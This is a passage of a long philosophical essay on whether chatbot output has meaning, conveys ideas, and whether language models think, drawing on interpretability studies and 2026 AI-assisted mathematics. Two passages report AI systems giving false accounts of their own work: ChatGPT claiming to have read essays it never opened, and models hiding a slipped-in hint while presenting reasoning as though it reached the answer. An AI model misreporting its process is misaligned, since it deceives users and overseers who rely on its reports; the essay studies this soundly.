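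Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned English only by intercepting two people's messages can't help one of them use sticks to fend off a bear. This example is weaker evidence now than it was in 2020. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, since far more than two people have written about both, and developers also train many models on pictures. Good advice doesn't prove that a chatbot understands, but the octopus's failure was supposed to show that it didn't.

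The octopus's reply about the catapult raises a separate problem. Bender and Koller say that the words don't themselves make sense, and that the islander makes sense of them. But the islander correctly reads them as praise, and the trouble is that nobody admired the catapult.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as a puzzle with three claims:

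1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

At least one of these claims must be false. Bender and her colleagues reject the first in the stochastic parrots paper, Stone and Stojnić reject the second, and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third in *Going Whole Hog* (2025).

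They defend the first claim by looking at how people criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised essays that it had not opened. When Guinzburg asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that she had never written. That reply was false, and only meaningful text can be false. Similarly, people complain that chatbots "hallucinate" sources, but a reference can be spurious only if it purports to refer to something.

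Bender's side can avoid the word "false" by saying that ChatGPT produced text that readers were liable to take as a false claim. Stone and Stojnić find this description cumbersome, but it may still be correct, and anyone can say that letters in the wind *would* be false if somebody had written them. Their more serious worry is that the same approach would make much of what people say an illusion too.

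They illustrate this with two cases involving a doctor. In the first, at 5 p.m., Dr. X looks at a watch that stopped at 4, points to Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means that Mary should have it at 6. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at 7 and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. In the second, Dr. X sends the nurse a text message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a test on a patient. He never meant to tell the nurse anything, but it would be bizarre to say the nurse only imagined that the message had a meaning.

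Katz gives a subtler example, in which a student hoping for a good grade assembles an essay out of phrases that sound academic. The teacher may read it better than anyone else could and still find a meaning that the student would not recognise. If a text's meaning is always what its author intended, then the student intended something they cannot recognise.

These cases refute the view that a sentence means only what its producer had in mind, but not the weaker view that somebody must intend to say *something*. Dr. X was speaking English on purpose, and the student meant to write an essay. Knapp and Michaels rely on this minimal intention when they write that "the speaker intends to speak", another line that Katz quotes.

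Slips of the tongue also count against the weaker view. A trivia contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has given a false answer and loses the point. The contestant meant to speak, but did not mean to say "rats". Sleep talking is a stronger case because the speaker intends nothing, yet if a sleeper mutters "The bridge is closed", a listener can report the sentence and translate it into French. The sleeper's knowledge of English produced the words, and that seems to be enough to give them meaning.

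### What makes a mark a word

Stone and Stojnić agree with Knapp and Michaels that a wave cannot write words, but for a different reason. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment, which goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and one for a noise, which people coined in imitation of the sound. According to the philosopher David Kaplan, the speaker's intention determines which word they have used. Stone and Stojnić think it depends on which item the speaker automatically selected from their mental vocabulary, and on the chain of earlier uses through which they acquired it. That selection can go wrong, as it did for the contestant. On this view, a wave cannot write words because it doesn't select anything from a vocabulary.

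A language model learns to distinguish the two English words spelled "racket". During training, it represents each occurrence as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. At first these numbers vary at random. Training then moves the numbers for occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction, because that helps to predict sporting words, and those for occurrences near "din" and "banging" in another. When the finished model writes "racket", one of the two patterns is active, and that pattern was formed by text from people who used that word. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the model produces real English words with their ordinary meanings. They compare it to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

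Inframethodology's *ChatGPT Can't Write* compares ChatGPT to three bags of paper slips, one holding names, another phrases such as "was once a", and the third professions. Drawing one slip from each produces a sensible string, such as "Zahra was once a carpenter", but nobody would say that the bags can write. The blog argues that ChatGPT cannot write either, and that its output becomes a text only when a person signs it.

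The blog is right that the bags don't write, but somebody wrote the slips in English and sorted them so that they would fit together, so the draw produces a sentence that any English speaker understands. The sentence is worthless as information because the draw did not depend on anybody called Zahra. A sentence can therefore have meaning without giving anyone a reason to believe it. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" because, in their view, a text can have it even if whatever produced it has no mind or intentions.

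The two explanations of the wave classify the six notices differently.

| Notice | Words, if words need somebody's intention? | Words, if words need a history in the language? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiker | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor | Yes, through its engineer | Yes |
| Model with data | Disputed | Yes |
| Model without data | Disputed | Yes |
| Copyist | Only through whoever wrote the sheet | Yes, through the sheet |
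| Wind | No | No |

Requiring a history seems better. It excludes the wind, as nearly everyone wants to, and includes the sleeper and the slip of the tongue without our having to invent intentions for them. It also fits how readers behave. Stone and Stojnić imagine the same conversation coming from a crowd of very fast human helpers, from a simple program that stitches together passages from a library, and from a real chatbot. In each case, the user reads the same sentences and can object to the same falsehoods.

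Producing sentences with the same meaning does not make the three producers alike. Bunz (2026) compares early transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with literary and philosophical theories of language in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*. Bunz holds that the meaning these transformers calculate "sits fundamentally differently in our world", even where the surface looks the same.

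### Which bridge, and which Robespierre

A sentence can have a meaning without being about anything in particular. When the model without data wrote "The bridge is closed" for a user who wanted sample text, the sentence wasn't about any actual bridge. If someone nailed the same sentence to a post, walkers would take it to be about the bridge ahead, and it would be false if that bridge were open.

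Many philosophers say that the speaker's intention settles what a word like "she" or "that" refers to. If so, much of what chatbots write would have no definite content. Stone and Stojnić answer with a sentence that readers find faulty: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The writer obviously means that Bush worships Thatcher. Yet readers take "her" as the wrong word for Reagan, because the two halves of the sentence are parallel and "her" stands where "Ronald Reagan" stood. If intention settled the reference, readers would take "her" to mean Thatcher. So rules of the language, which a chatbot can follow, settle at least some of what philosophers attribute to intentions. These rules don't explain the bridge example, since no earlier sentence on the post mentions a bridge. There, the position of the post settles the reference.

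Names are a better test, because a chatbot has never met the people it mentions. In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen start from a variation on Putnam's ant, in which ants leave tracks that happen to spell a sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and a friend sends the same sentence in a message. Only the friend has said something about Peano, even if the sentence is false and the friend could not tell him from any other mathematician. The friend's use of the name goes back, through other people's uses, to people who knew Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may be more like the friend than the ants, because they are trained on words with histories of that kind.

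The main difficulty is that the philosopher Saul Kripke, who made this picture of names famous, included an intention in it. In his account, people who pick up a name must intend to use it for whatever the person they learned it from used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. As Stone and Stojnić describe the position, Mandelkern and Linzen treat ChatGPT as a member of the linguistic community, and a system might have simple intentions, such as to use a word, while lacking richer ones. Stone and Stojnić drop the intention requirement. For them, the aardvark's owner has coined a new word that happens to sound like the old one.

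A history of use cannot explain what a newly invented name refers to. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised this problem in 2024 while examining the idea that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on content that people have put into them. Asked to rename a real historical figure and describe that person, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, sat on the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. No earlier writer had used it for him, so Lederman and Mahowald argued that it can refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to, which would make the model more than a photocopier.

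Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a friend who plays the same game and writes the same description, but is thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and has the history mixed up. They think the text is still about Robespierre. This is less obvious than they suggest. Kripke argued that if Gödel had stolen his theorem from a man called Schmidt, "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, whatever description people associated with the name. By the same reasoning, one could say that the friend has said false things about Barras. The disagreement matters less to readers, who have only the text to go by, and its description fits Robespierre.

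For Cappelen and Dever, none of this is a puzzle, because they hold that ChatGPT has intentions, beliefs and desires. They also point out that things outside a running program can tie its words to the world, including the training data and the errors that training penalises. This point about reference is helpful, and one can accept it without the rest of their view. It shows how a model's word "apple" might be about apples, but not that the model wants to tell anybody about them.

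### Thoughts that nobody has

If machine-written sentences have meanings, they may also convey ideas, depending on whether an idea is a content or a mental event. The logician Gottlob Frege drew this distinction in "The Thought" (1918), using "idea" for the mental event and "thought" for the content, which can mislead English readers.

An idea in Frege's sense needs an owner, and no two people can have the same idea, just as nobody can have another person's headache. Frege argued that the Pythagorean theorem is not an idea. If it were, each person would have a private theorem, and two people who seemed to disagree about it would be talking about different things. He concluded that the theorem is neither a physical object nor anything in a mind, and that people grasp thoughts like it but do not make them. The theorem was true before anybody discovered it, just as a planet affects other planets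 before anyone has seen it.

On Frege's view, a thought doesn't need a thinker, so the sensor's notice can express one. But this gives defenders of machine-written text little help, because the false thought that the bridge is open exists too. As with Nick Drozd's list of all possible texts, the mere existence of a thought cannot explain how a walker comes to know that the bridge is closed.

The philosopher Karl Popper came closer to the case of machines in "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", a lecture from 1967. He held that people create theories and arguments, much as spiders create webs, but that these then exist independently of their makers. One of his examples is a set of books of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed. Libraries may stock the books for years before anybody uses them, and nobody may ever look at many of the figures. Popper still counted each figure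 as knowledge, in what he called the objective sense. In his view, something is a book because somebody could understand it, even if nobody ever does.

Content that nobody grasps is not yet an idea that anybody has communicated. Popper could have accepted this objection, because his claim was about knowledge. The objection no longer applies once an engineer looks up a logarithm in the book, because the engineer then learns, by reading, something that no person had ever known. The programmer meant the tables to be correct but never had this particular figure in mind, just as the engineer who installed the sensor never thought about this particular closure.

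Looking up a number may seem too trivial to count as receiving an idea. Until recently, no machine had produced a much more interesting test case.

### A proof that nobody had understood

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the approximate answers that standard methods give is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans seemed to understand hardly any of the new proofs yet.

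His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this conjecture for many years and tried to read the proof that night. She told him the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without saying why that work applied, and it relied on a "completely new bizarre code". When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for a reasonable statement of what one component did, it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

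That evening, the proof was like one of Popper's unread books of logarithms. Mathematicians had learned that the conjecture is true, and they could rely on the certificate for that. The ideas in the proof were on the page, where a patient reader could extract them, but they had not reached anybody. Moshkovitz's complaint about the writing makes sense only if the paper had something to convey and was conveying it poorly. She also thought there was plenty to learn from it.

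### A counterexample and its explanation

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. Each such map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map. If it is never zero, the map is reversible near any point, so different inputs close to that point give different outputs. The conjecture held that the map must then be reversible as a whole.

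It is false in three or more dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample by computer. They note that Levent Alpöge announced it on July 20, 2026, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, broke the news in a very casual post on the social network X. The map sends three numbers x, y and z to these three:

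- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first line gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the last gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

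A reader who does the calculation can know that the conjecture is false without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. But the formula doesn't show why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why the counterexample looks like a miracle. The determinant could have had about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them vanish, although each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

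Other people had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote the explanation to rely on fewer unexplained coincidences. His version starts from the fact that the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. So the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one usually sends three different pairs to the same cubic, and therefore cannot be reversed, as a counterexample requires.

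The map must also be reversible near every point. Tao arranged this by keeping only the pairs for which a quantity called the resultant equals 1. The resultant is zero when the two factors share a root, so in the remaining pairs the linear factor never shares a root with the quadratic. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to which factor.

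The last step cuts the problem down to three dimensions. For one kind of cut, the remaining pairs correspond exactly to ordinary three-dimensional space, and a change of variables gives Claude's map with the same coefficients. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

Alpöge's announcement therefore gave readers a map that proves the conjecture false, while Tao's post gave them an explanation that lets a mathematician see where the map comes from and perhaps build others. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that AI systems generally don't explain their answers, and offer a partial explanation that accounts for the combinations of variables in the map but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. The division between machines supplying results and people supplying ideas was not strict.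 Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, and by November the roles had been reversed.

### Ideas that began in a machine

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects everything in a network, such as the paths a council would build to join all its villages for the least money. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that finds it without random choices and in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best known method was slower than linear by a factor that grows so slowly that it would never exceed about four in practice. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem.

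On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm whose main ideas, they wrote, were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on shortest paths through networks, cited the result before the end of the month.

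The published paper easily meets the thinking-speaker requirement, because Khanna, Putterman and Song understand the algorithm and mean to convey it. They need not have thought of it first, just as teachers can convey other people's ideas. The hard case came earlier, when the three were reading text written by Astra. If machine-written text communicates no ideas, they did not get the main ideas from it, yet they say those ideas were not their own.

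The output seems to have conveyed ideas, not just prompted them. Khanna, Putterman and Song checked the ideas they had been given, which they could do only because there was already something definite to check. A falling apple might prompt a physicist to think of a law of gravity, but it does not state one, so the physicist has to supply the whole thought.

A critic might say that the ideas belonged to the people whose papers were in Astra's training data, and that Astra passed them on as monks who knew no geometry could pass on Euclid by copying him. Some of the ideas must have come from those papers, as they would for any human author. But a monk's copy contains only what Euclid wrote, whereas none of the earlier papers contained a deterministic linear-time algorithm, so somebody or something combined the ideas in a way that solved the problem.

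A critic can still insist that an idea is a mental event, and that no such event took place until a person read the output. This may be true. Whether producing a proof shows that a system thinks is a question about minds, and we can't answer it by examining the algorithm. But if the critic is right, the claim that Astra's text conveyed no ideas means only that Khanna, Putterman and Song were the first to have those ideas. They still learned from the text how to find a minimum spanning tree in linear time without random choices, which nobody had been able to tell them before.

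## What thinking requires, and whether language models do it

Khanna, Putterman and Song learned their algorithm's main ideas from a program. Whether the program had those ideas before the researchers read them depends on whether it thinks, and the four-step argument against machine-written text assumes that it does not. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of thinking that do not mention human beings, and a program can meet one and fail another.

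### Answering whatever comes up

In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines built to look and act like people and gave two ways to tell them from real people. Such a machine might speak when somebody touched it, asking what they wanted or crying out in pain, but it could never arrange its words "to reply appropriately to everything that may be said in its presence". It would also fail at some tasks, however well it did others, because each of its parts suits only one kind of action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument". *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) quotes both passages.

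Descartes treated apt speech as evidence of thought, and according to Freire and colleagues he considered it the only reliable outward sign. But one could instead define thinking as the ability to respond aptly, in words, to whatever comes up. The sensor at the bridge is the kind of machine Descartes had in mind, since it produces one sentence in response to one stimulus, whereas he thought a machine like a chatbot was inconceivable.

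Alan Turing's imitation game (1950) is a practical version of this idea. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless" to discuss, and he would not settle it by how people commonly use the words. But he predicted that usage would change, and that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

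Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the imitation game well. Passing the test therefore gives a machine a good claim to think, although a machine that fails may just think differently. Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test, according to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026).

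The philosopher Ned Block published the best-known counterexample in 1981. In it, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. A machine searches this list for a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as the programmers do, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

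A language model cannot work like Block's machine, because the list would be too long. Suppose only three words would make sense at each point in a conversation. A conversation of 200 words could then go in 3²⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁹⁵, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any device that fits in a building and can talk about anything must therefore work out most of its replies rather than look them up. Block knew nobody could build his machine, but argued that a definition must also be right about merely possible cases. That is fair, so the machine refutes the definition, but it gives no reason to think that an actual chatbot is a lookup table. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited and they write text found nowhere in their training data.

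A more plausible doubt is that models respond appropriately only to questions similar to those in their training data. In 2023 researchers found that models able to solve hard mathematical problems could still fail on variations of the trick question "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" Sceptics say such failures show that the models had memorised patterns. But people make similar mistakes, and are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models on the same kinds of problem.

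Testing models on questions that could not have been in their training data would settle the matter. Models answered such questions in 2026 when they proved new mathematical results, since those proofs did not exist when the models were trained. By Descartes's standard for speech, the strongest current systems therefore think, at least about mathematics. A program that proves a theorem and then misjudges an easy puzzle is still uneven in the way he expected machines to be, but many mathematicians are uneven in the same way.

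### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Block's machine is a reason to define thinking by a system's internal processes. On this definition, a system thinks if it represents a subject, draws inferences from what it represents, and can plan what it will say before saying it. Researchers can test part of this by examining and changing a model's internal numbers.

The best-known experiment was done on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute that approximates the model using about 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a place. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at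 the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed beforehand that Claude was writing word by word without much forethought.

They then changed those features and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, the line ended in "jaguar", as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports. They also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They tried changing the features at different points in the carrot poem, but only changes at the line break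 had an effect.

In another test, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Claude also used a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, but that link cannot explain the change.

These are good demonstrations that a model can plan and infer, but they don't show that models usually do. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also chose their examples from the cases where the method had worked.

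Studies of openly available models have since produced more mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models by adding a pattern for a different rhyme at the end of a poem's first line. This changed the rhyme and often the words before it. They also took second lines that models had written without interference, removed the poem's first line and the second line's final word, and asked the model to complete the second line. The new word fitted the missing rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been leading towards that rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal, even in models with only a billion weights.

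Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count something as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular word later and to write what leads up to that word. A model that has already represented "Austin" by the middle of "The capital of Texas is Austin" may meet the first condition, but it would have written "is" anyway. They found that the 14-billion-weight Qwen-3 model met both conditions over a short distance. Asked to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it was going to write "accountant", and disabling the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In couplets, they could push the larger models towards a new rhyme, but the words the models then wrote before it did not lead to that rhyme any better than the original words had.

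The two studies overlap in the models they tested, so they do seem to disagree about couplets. Ma and Rui (2026) give one reason for caution in *Where's the Plan?*. They trained probes on the models' internal numbers, as Kwon did, and could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced the numbers at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to the other rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The rest, including a model with 70 billion weights, did not use the information at the line break and kept relying on the last word of the first line. So planning a whole line ahead seems real in some models and weak or absent in many others, at least among models much smaller than the best of 2026.

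### When models describe their own reasoning

The steps that many models write before answering are sometimes a poor guide to their inner process. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59, it estimated the total at about 92 along one path, worked out along another that the last digit must be 5, and combined the two to get 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to do it in a different way.

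*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into a question, which often changed the model's answer, and then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. On a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", a model chose an intermediate value that would produce 4, then presented its steps as though they had led there.

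On easy questions, a model's written reasoning may not contribute to its answer at all. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four answers a model would finally choose, and compared them with a second program that was given only the written reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost immediately, long before it was clear from the text. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement, where 0 means the same rate, was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on easy questions, with about the same accuracy.

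So on an easy question, the model may have its answer before it writes its "reasoning". That is a problem for anyone who trusts the text, but it is also some evidence that the model thinks before it speaks. On a hard question, writing the steps seems to be part of how it reaches the answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*) point out that a probe may be detecting the word a model is about to write rather than a decision. They gave a small model puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it mentioned a wrong one. The probe predicted that next mention 97% of the time (chance was 23%), but the final answer only 22% of the time (chance was 19%). This is a serious warning for studies that use probes to detect decisions. It weakens Boppana and colleagues' result on easy questions less, because when Han and colleagues tested another model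 on the same kind of general-knowledge question, with its reasoning switched on, the probe detected the final answer more strongly than the next mention.

Some models can detect changes to their own internal numbers, though not dependably. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that apparent introspection is often an illusion, but that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states correctly. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten labelled positions. They either added the pattern for some concept to the model's internal numbers at one position or changed nothing, then asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The text was the same either way, so a model could not find the answer by reading it. Guessing among the ten positions would succeed 10%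 of the time.

| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, since Zou and colleagues used the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Critics also suspect that the models notice only that something is odd, without being otherwise aware of their own states. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change is a kind of introspection, provided the report depends on the change. Results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when a 32-billion-weight model was simply asked whether researchers had injected a concept, injecting one raised its probability of saying "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Better prompts made the difference much larger. Asking a chatbot whether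 it is thinking is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

### How much inner process is enough

Defining thinking by inner process also has a hard case, a car's navigation system. It represents the roads, infers the fastest route, and plans every turn before it speaks the first instruction, yet few people would say that it thinks. Requiring that a thinker's representations can be wrong does not exclude it, because an old map can send a driver to a bridge that no longer exists. One can exclude it by requiring, as Descartes did, that a thinker use its representations for many purposes, or one can accept that it thinks a little about roads. Language models meet the requirement of generality much better than the navigation system does.

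Researchers could run an experiment like the one with Texas on the model that wrote the notice from the sensor's reading. They could find the model's representation of the closed bridge, swap it for that of an open one, and see whether the notice changed. If it did, that would show that the words came from a representation of the bridge's condition. It is harder to establish whether the model also *believes* that the bridge is closed. When asked for sample text about a closed bridge, the same model presumably represents one too, without treating the closure as a fact. Researchers have trained probes to pick out the statements a model treats as true, but Millière and Buckner report that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found these probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on. The probes had learned something other than truth, perhaps what an ordinary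 encyclopedia sentence looks like.

### Understanding, and what it is like

John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules for matching the shapes and passes out answers that a native speaker could have written. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands neither the questions nor his answers. By this argument, a language model's fluent answers would not show that it understands them.

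According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of what answers the questions. The room as a whole, with its rules and slips of paper, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that Searle would know about any understanding that took place in his head. If asked in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, but if asked in Chinese, he would hand over a fluent note saying yes. It is not clear why the English answer should settle the question. The systems reply blocks Searle's argument but gives no reason to think that the room understands. People who reject his conclusion usually do so because they already expect the right organisation to be enough for understanding.

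Searle held that brains are machines, and that another machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He never said which powers these are, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

A clearer version of the demand is that something thinks only if it has conscious experience, so that there is something it is like to be it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled in 1908 that, after he had put a problem aside, a central idea about it came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, though he had not been thinking about it. He concluded that his mind had been working on the problem unconsciously. If he was right, there can be thinking that nobody experiences, which is a difficulty for this version. Searle later answered, in effect, that unconscious states are mental only if they could become conscious. This condition would count Poincaré's unconscious states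 as mental, but not those of a machine that is never conscious.

No one knows whether any language model is conscious, and there is no agreed test. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that the right pattern of inputs and outputs is enough for a conscious mind, whatever goes on in between, and concedes that most experts set the bar much higher. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with a list of features drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. They thought no system of that time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. What a model says about its own consciousness is poor evidence, since it learned to talk about experience from people who have it. The experiments on introspection don't help much either,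 because a system could report on its internal states without feeling anything. Settling the question would probably require a theory of consciousness that most scientists accept.

### Interpreting other speakers

Donald Davidson argued for a different requirement in "Thought and Talk" (1975), that a creature can have thoughts only if it interprets the speech of others. He observed that beliefs come in networks, so nobody can think that a bridge is closed without many other beliefs about bridges and what people use them for. He also held that to believe something, one must grasp that one could be mistaken, and so must have the concept of belief. He thought this concept arises when people interpret each other. If a hiker at a locked gate hears someone say that the bridge is open, the hiker must distinguish what the speaker believes from what is true in order to understand the remark.

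An example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm makes this hard to accept. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog stands barking up the oak. Almost anyone would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson denied it, and would also have had to deny that a baby looking for a toy in the wrong box thinks the toy is there. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he admitted that he could not prove that talking with others is the only way to acquire the idea of a mistake. Still, his definition isn't biased towards human beings, because it excludes human infants and would include any other creature that could take part in a conversation.

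Language models constantly interpret what people say, so conversation might seem to give them all they need to think. Psychologists' tests offer some support. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) reviews studies that gave models stories about characters with false beliefs, indirect requests and irony. The best models sometimes did better than people, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and how the model was trained. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores, possibly because it rewards attention to what the other party knows and wants. Ward calls the evidence on personhood mixed.

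Davidson himself doubted that typed conversation would be enough, arguing in "Turing's Test" (1990) that an interrogator who sees only the messages cannot tell what the machine's words are about, if anything. Elsewhere he described the basic situation as a triangle, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. A chatbot that has only text has at best an indirect place in such a triangle. The model with data has a more direct place, because it and a warden can both respond to the bridge.

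Suppose the warden writes to the system, "It's open. They're only painting the rail." A system that always accepted the correction, or always repeated the sensor's reading, would not be interpreting the warden. A system that could work out whether the warden, the sensor or its own earlier notice was wrong, and kept doing so over months and in many wordings, would be doing much of what Davidson asks for. Developers could build and test such a system. A single notice on a post provides no evidence of interpretation, because there is nobody for the model to interpret.

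### Whether answering a question takes a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from everyday observation. They say that people can usually tell when somebody has answered a question, and can tell in the same way that ChatGPT has answered one. On their view, answering a question requires understanding it, having beliefs about the subject and intending to reply. So anyone justified in saying that ChatGPT answers questions is, they argue, equally justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions. They think critics start from the wrong end when they examine how the program works and then ask whether that could amount to thought. They call this the "Just an X" fallacy, as in "it is just a next-word predictor".

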